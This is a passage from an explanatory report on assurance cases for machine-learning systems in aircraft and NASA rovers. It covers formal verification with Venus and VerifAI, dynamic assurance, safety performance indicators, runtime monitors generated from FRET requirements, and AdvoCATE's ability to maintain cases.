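| The inputs satisfy the tool's assumptions | {n} uses only ReLU activation functions, and linear constraints define {X} and the allowed outputs | The landing network uses only ReLU, and its constraints are linear |
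| The output provides the guarantee | Venus reports that the property holds | Venus reports that the property holds for *ε* = 1 |

ReLU is a simple function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The landing network uses it in its two hidden layers, but its final layer uses a different function, the sigmoid, to turn a score *z* into a probability:

*σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

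The claim in the middle row is therefore false, and a result from Venus can't yet support the claim at the top.

Kouvaros and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out the sigmoid and using Venus to check the score *z* instead of the probability. The sigmoid always increases with *z*, so the probability is at least 0.75 exactly when *z* is at least ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The assumption now holds, but the argument must also include the claim that the two checks are equivalent.

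Suppose an engineer removes the sigmoid but forgets to convert the threshold, and uses Venus to check whether the score stays above 0.75. A score of 0.75 corresponds to a probability of only about 0.68. Venus could correctly report that the property holds even though the network estimates a probability of 0.70 for some nearby situation, and the aircraft would continue landing. The network satisfies Venus's assumptions, and the proof is sound but establishes the wrong property. A check on the type of network would not catch this mistake, but a reviewer who saw the extra claim about the two thresholds might.

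### The aircraft demonstrations

Šljivo, Denney and Menzies demonstrated their method on two verification tools, both applied to neural networks for aircraft. The tools are probably Venus and VerifAI. The paper's abstract doesn't name them, but its reference list includes studies that used Venus and VerifAI on Boeing systems. The teams that carried out those studies produced the results below.

Kouvaros and colleagues tested the landing network on 50 safe situations and 50 that ended in a collision. It was robust in all the safe ones, even at the largest *ε* they tried, 1.5. It was robust in 48 of the collision situations at *ε* = 0.5, 47 at *ε* = 1 and 45 at *ε* = 1.5. Each check took less than a second.

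Their other network was much larger, with about 100,000 neurons, and sorted images into people, vehicles and unfamiliar objects. The team chose 20 images that it classified correctly and ran Venus for up to two hours on each to check whether small changes to the pixels could alter the classification.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
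| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In one counterexample, a barely altered picture of a vehicle was classified as an unfamiliar object. An assurance case has to record the verification time-outs as open questions, because they neither prove a property nor show that it fails.

The second study concerns TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a neural network to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used VerifAI to search simulated conditions for failures, and found some in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. They worked out the causes and retrained the network, which eliminated several kinds of failure and improved overall performance.

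A specification for VerifAI's search would need a weaker guarantee than one for Venus. If Venus reports that a property holds, it holds for every input in the stated range, but when a search of simulations finds no failure, the next simulation might still contain one. Stating each guarantee explicitly shows this difference, which labelling both results "formally verified" would hide.

### What people still have to judge

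A tool specification can list an assumption without showing that it is true. Software can easily check whether a network uses ReLU, but whether the landing aircraft's sensors stay within *ε* of the truth depends on the sensors, the weather and the other vehicle. Kouvaros and colleagues apply the same *ε* to position, heading and speed but give no units for it, so an engineer would have to establish how large an error the proof covers.

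The property may also matter less for safety than it appears. The network had already predicted all 50 collision situations correctly, so the results don't cover collisions it missed. The image network had an overall error rate of about 30%, and proving that it classifies a picture consistently is of little use when the classification is wrong. A counterexample also isn't always a fault. Kouvaros and colleagues suggest that changing the inputs of a collision situation may produce one where the vehicles would miss each other, in which case a lower estimate is correct.

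Someone must also decide whether to trust the verification tool, Venus. It turns each question into a large optimisation problem and passes it to a separate program, Gurobi, so the guarantee depends on both programs. The team had to rewrite part of Venus for the image network because the original ran out of memory or time, so past experience with the original is weaker evidence that the new version is reliable.

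*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that these methods become impractical for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. Their success also depends on the size of the changes being checked. In the image study, Venus settled all 20 cases for the smallest changes but only half for the largest. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that researchers have proved selected properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, including ten for early versions of one system, but have not used formal verification to show that a network follows its intended policy across every possible input.

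Precision also takes work, and *Formal Assurance Arguments*, a paper in NASA's archive, questions whether putting assurance arguments into formal logic would improve them enough to justify the effort. This objection applies less to the 2023 method because engineers can reuse a tool's specification. But someone who understands the tool has to write that specification first, and a non-expert who relies on it is unlikely to notice a missing assumption.

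## How can an assurance case be checked while the system is operating?

Engineers can install runtime monitors, which are programs that check stated properties while the system runs, and compare the results with the estimates in the assurance case. Šljivo and colleagues did this for an experimental NASA rover in 2024. The monitors' results appeared on an operator's screen but did not go back into AdvoCATE.

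### Why estimates made in advance can fail

An assurance case depends on estimates, such as how often a sensor fails or how dependably a control works. Engineers often get these estimates from tests, but conditions in service may differ. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) studied a system like TaxiNet, which must keep a taxiing aircraft within 2 metres of the runway centreline. They trained a version of its neural network only in clear weather, then had it estimate the aircraft's position in a simulation of an overcast day. The network recognised only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was too far from the centreline.

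The way people use a system also changes. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) focuses on "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safety measures to improve performance. A busy airport might let the taxiing aircraft stray further before a backup takes over, to get aircraft off the runway sooner. If nothing goes wrong, the airport might then relax another safety measure. The risk can rise well above the approved level before the first accident.

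### Dynamic assurance cases

Denney, Habli and Pai suggested in 2015 that monitoring data should prompt changes to a safety case. In 2020, Asaadi, Denney and colleagues proposed the dynamic assurance case, in which engineers or software re-evaluate some of the justifications with data from operation. They presented it as a general framework for autonomous systems that use machine learning, in an article subtitled *A Pathway to Trusted Autonomy*.

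The taxiing study gives an example of such data. Its assurance measure, the quantity used to judge whether a justification still holds, is a probability:

Pr(|*d*| < 2 m)

Here *d* is the aircraft's true distance from the centreline. A statistical model calculates the probability from the camera images and the network's estimates, and forecasts it for the next two seconds. If the chance that the aircraft is too far out reaches 30%, the claim no longer holds and the aircraft can slow down or stop. In the overcast test, the model detected 99% of the real violations but raised a false alarm in 20% of the cases where the aircraft was within bounds.

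A computer can act on this number immediately. Asaadi and colleagues recommend updating the written argument between missions rather than during them, because it is meant to convince people.

### Safety performance indicators

In 2023, Denney and colleagues described how AdvoCATE could use data from many missions. They distinguish three things:

- **Measure:** something directly observable, such as altitude
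- **Metric:** a value calculated from measures, such as the number of short landings per 10,000
- **Indicator:** a target for a metric over a stated period

AdvoCATE links a safety performance indicator to the part of the assurance case it concerns, such as a claim or an assumption. The 2023 slides show arguments with nodes in traffic-light colours. A goal is green only if every goal below it is green, and under the strictest rule a single red subgoal turns it red.

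Three colours show little about how strong the support is. In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) proposes that engineers use words such as "very high" to express their beliefs. A small programming language then combines these beliefs from the bottom of the argument to the top, and a belief can depend on the current value of an indicator.

Denney and Pai use indicators to update the risk estimate itself. In their illustrative example, one of the taxiing aircraft's controls switches off the neural network if the aircraft strays too far. It worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its integrity starts at 0.75. The operator then relaxes the control, and it fails to meet its original requirement in 4 of the next 10 taxi operations. Combining the two sets of results gives a new integrity:

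(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 30/42 ≈ 0.71

The same data also raise the estimate of how often something obscures the centreline. Together, these changes increase the probability of running off the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, about 1.5 times the baseline. The risk category stays the same, so a hazard log that recorded only categories would not show the increase. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the probability rises to 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the baseline and breaches the safety target even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

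The example counts operations inconsistently. The new integrity value is based on ten tests of the control, six of them successful, but the estimate for the obscured centreline is based on the centreline being obscured only four times. If those were the only times the aircraft needed the control, the control failed every time, and its integrity should be 24/36 ≈ 0.67. To estimate integrity, engineers have to know how often the system needed a control and how often that control failed.

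### From a bow-tie diagram to a monitor

Šljivo, Mavridou, Schumann, Perez, Vlastos and Carter demonstrated their 2024 framework on Troupe, an Ames project to develop a fleet of rovers that map their surroundings together. Each rover runs NASA's core Flight System (cFS), in which applications exchange messages over a shared "software bus". One application, LOCIO, determines the rover's position.

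The first step is to choose assurance measures from the bow-tie diagrams. One of Troupe's hazards is a wrong position estimate, which can make a rover hit an obstacle or wait indefinitely for a better estimate. The position sensor is noisy, so the rover uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines successive readings with a prediction of how the rover moves. Very large errors can still throw the filter off. Two further controls are meant to stop them first:

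- A range check discards readings beyond a fixed threshold.
- A plausibility check looks for changes that the rover's speed, heading or pattern of movement makes impossible.

The team initially estimated that each control would catch 99% of the large errors it was designed for, so one in 100 would reach the filter. If a control caught only 90%, ten times as many would get through, and the residual risk would be higher than stated in the case. Suitable assurance measures include the number of position errors detected and the trend in the error over the last few seconds.

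The second step is to write the requirements in FRET's restricted English. For example, the quality of the position signal can be critical, low or good, and requirement L5-LOC-004 is that a monitor must raise a flag if the quality stays critical for more than one second. In FRET, this becomes "whenever pos_qf_critical LOCIO shall within 1 seconds satisfy pos_qf_low".

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
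| Scope | Left blank | The requirement applies at all times |
| Condition | whenever pos_qf_critical | Each time the quality is critical |
| Component | LOCIO | The positioning application |
| Shall | shall | The behaviour is mandatory |
| Timing | within 1 seconds | The response has one second to occur |
| Response | satisfy pos_qf_low | The quality must improve to "low" |

In temporal logic, which describes how things change over time, this is roughly:

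G(critical → F<sub>[0,1]</sub> low)

G means "always", and F<sub>[0,1]</sub> means "at some point within the next second". One possible problem is easier to notice in the formula than in English. If the quality jumps straight from critical to good, it may never count as "low", and the rover would then violate the requirement even though the quality had recovered. Whether this can happen depends on how the team defined "low". An engineer can try such a sequence in FRET's simulator to see whether it satisfies the requirement.

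In the third step, the team generated the monitors using two sets of tools. Ogma takes a list of what to monitor and a database showing which cFS message carries each value, and generates a complete cFS application. The application's monitoring code comes from Copilot, a language for writing monitors. Copilot's compiler produces C code that runs in predictable time and limited memory, and a verifier can prove that this code matches the Copilot specification.

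R2U2, the other tool, runs as a separate application and reads messages from the software bus, so the team didn't have to change the rover's control code. It can also help diagnose problems. For example, if a rover doesn't move after a command to go forward, the motor current can help distinguish a motor fault from wheels spinning in dust.

R2U2 ran only once a second on Troupe, which is coarse for a requirement with a one-second limit. Suppose the quality becomes critical just after one check and stays critical for a second and a half. It is critical at the next check and low at the one after, so the rover appears to have met the requirement.

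In the final step, the rover sends the results to OpenC3 Cosmos, the ground control software that operators use to supervise the rovers. The results appear as live values alongside the rover's other data.

### The Troupe experiment

The published experiment used one rover and lasted a few minutes. The team moved the rover around as follows.

| Time | Rover |
|---|---|
| 0–60 s | Stationary on a table |
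| 60–90 s | Moved slightly, still on the table |
| 90–110 s | Moved off the table and back |
| About 130 s | Moved quickly away from the table |
| 150 s to the end | Back on the table, stationary |

The monitors produced these results:

- **Invalid positions:** Copilot counted violations, which coincided with unreasonable estimates of position and speed in one direction.
- **Signal quality:** R2U2 found no violation of L5-LOC-004 except during start-up. The quality sometimes fell below the optimal level of 70% when the rover moved, but never became low or critical.
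- **Movement:** R2U2 judged whether the rover was stationary from both the raw position signal and a one-second average. The average produced fewer brief false alarms but suffered from the signal dropouts that Copilot had reported.
- **Location and speed:** R2U2 also reported when the rover was on the table and when its speed exceeded a set limit.

This shows that the software can take a requirement from FRET to a working monitor and then to an operator's screen, but it provides little evidence about safety. Šljivo and colleagues don't report how many large errors occurred or what share of them each control caught, so the 99% estimates remain untested. They also didn't recalculate the residual risk, and a single rover on and around a table can't show how the fleet would perform.

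Testing the estimates would take much more data. The paper doesn't include a calculation, but a simple one gives the scale. If a control catches each error with probability 0.99, the probability that it catches *n* independent errors in a row is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95% confidence that the true figure is at least 99%, this must be below 0.05:

0.99<sup>299</sup> ≈ 0.0495

A control would therefore have to catch all of 299 errors. If it missed one, the required total would rise to 473. Each control needs its own set of errors, because the two controls deal with different kinds. The errors must also be independent, so one signal dropout that produces 20 bad readings is closer to one error than to 20.

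The team also has to count the errors that a control misses. They can't get this number from the control's own log, so they would need an independent record of the rover's position, perhaps from cameras around the test area.

### Do the results reach AdvoCATE?

The 2024 framework did not connect Cosmos to the assurance case in AdvoCATE. An operator could watch the violation count rise in Cosmos while the assurance case still showed the original 99%. Šljivo and colleagues left this connection for future work and suggested two ways to make it. The measurements could go directly into the assurance case, or AdvoCATE could generate the screens that operators use in Cosmos.

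Denney and Pai have since built part of what this requires. Their 2024 paper describes a preliminary version of AdvoCATE that imports live data from simulations or external sensors and calculates indicators over several missions. A table lists each indicator next to the claims or controls it concerns, in green if it meets its target and in red if it doesn't. A dashboard ranks hazards by risk and controls by integrity.

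This is probably the "dynamic dashboard" in Brat's April 2025 slides, which give no details of how it works. Brat says that FRET connects to the monitors Copilot and R2U2, but mentions no connection from them to AdvoCATE. Denney's June 2024 slides list an interface through which other programs can add and modify data in AdvoCATE, and this could provide the connection. There seems to be no published example of Troupe's data reaching an assurance case this way.

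Even with live data, people still have to do much of the work. The preliminary version uses a single value for each integrity and ignores the uncertainty around it, so 3 successes in 4 tests count the same as 300 in 400. Denney and Pai also leave to future work a method for changing the system and its safety case when the indicators show a problem.

### Can AdvoCATE maintain a case?

Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, write that with AdvoCATE "no assurance case maintenance is possible", citing only the 2018 paper on the tool. The claim is too strong even for the 2018 version, which could regenerate an argument from updated hazard data, and it doesn't describe the later version with live indicators.

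When part of a project changes, their own system, the Evidential Tool Bus, identifies which claims the change affects and reruns the relevant verification tools. In their example of a self-parking car, if the requirements change, the system repeats the checks on the requirements. It repeats the checks on the car's components only if the results of the requirements checks have changed. Published accounts of AdvoCATE don't describe it doing this, so a narrower version of the criticism is fair.

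An outside group, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, has built something similar for one verification tool, PRISM, which calculates the probability of events in a model. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes their plug-in, using the example of a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. Whenever an engineer saves a changed list of properties, the plug-in reruns PRISM and writes a new argument in AdvoCATE's format.

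The plug-in belongs to a planned framework that covers design, operation and later changes to the system, but the group has built only the design stage so far. They criticise the 2021 inspection rover study for having no way to adapt during operation, though they haven't yet built their own runtime monitors. For now, an engineer adds labels to the finished argument by hand to show where monitors will connect. The paper doesn't explain whether the plug-in keeps these labels when it regenerates the argument.
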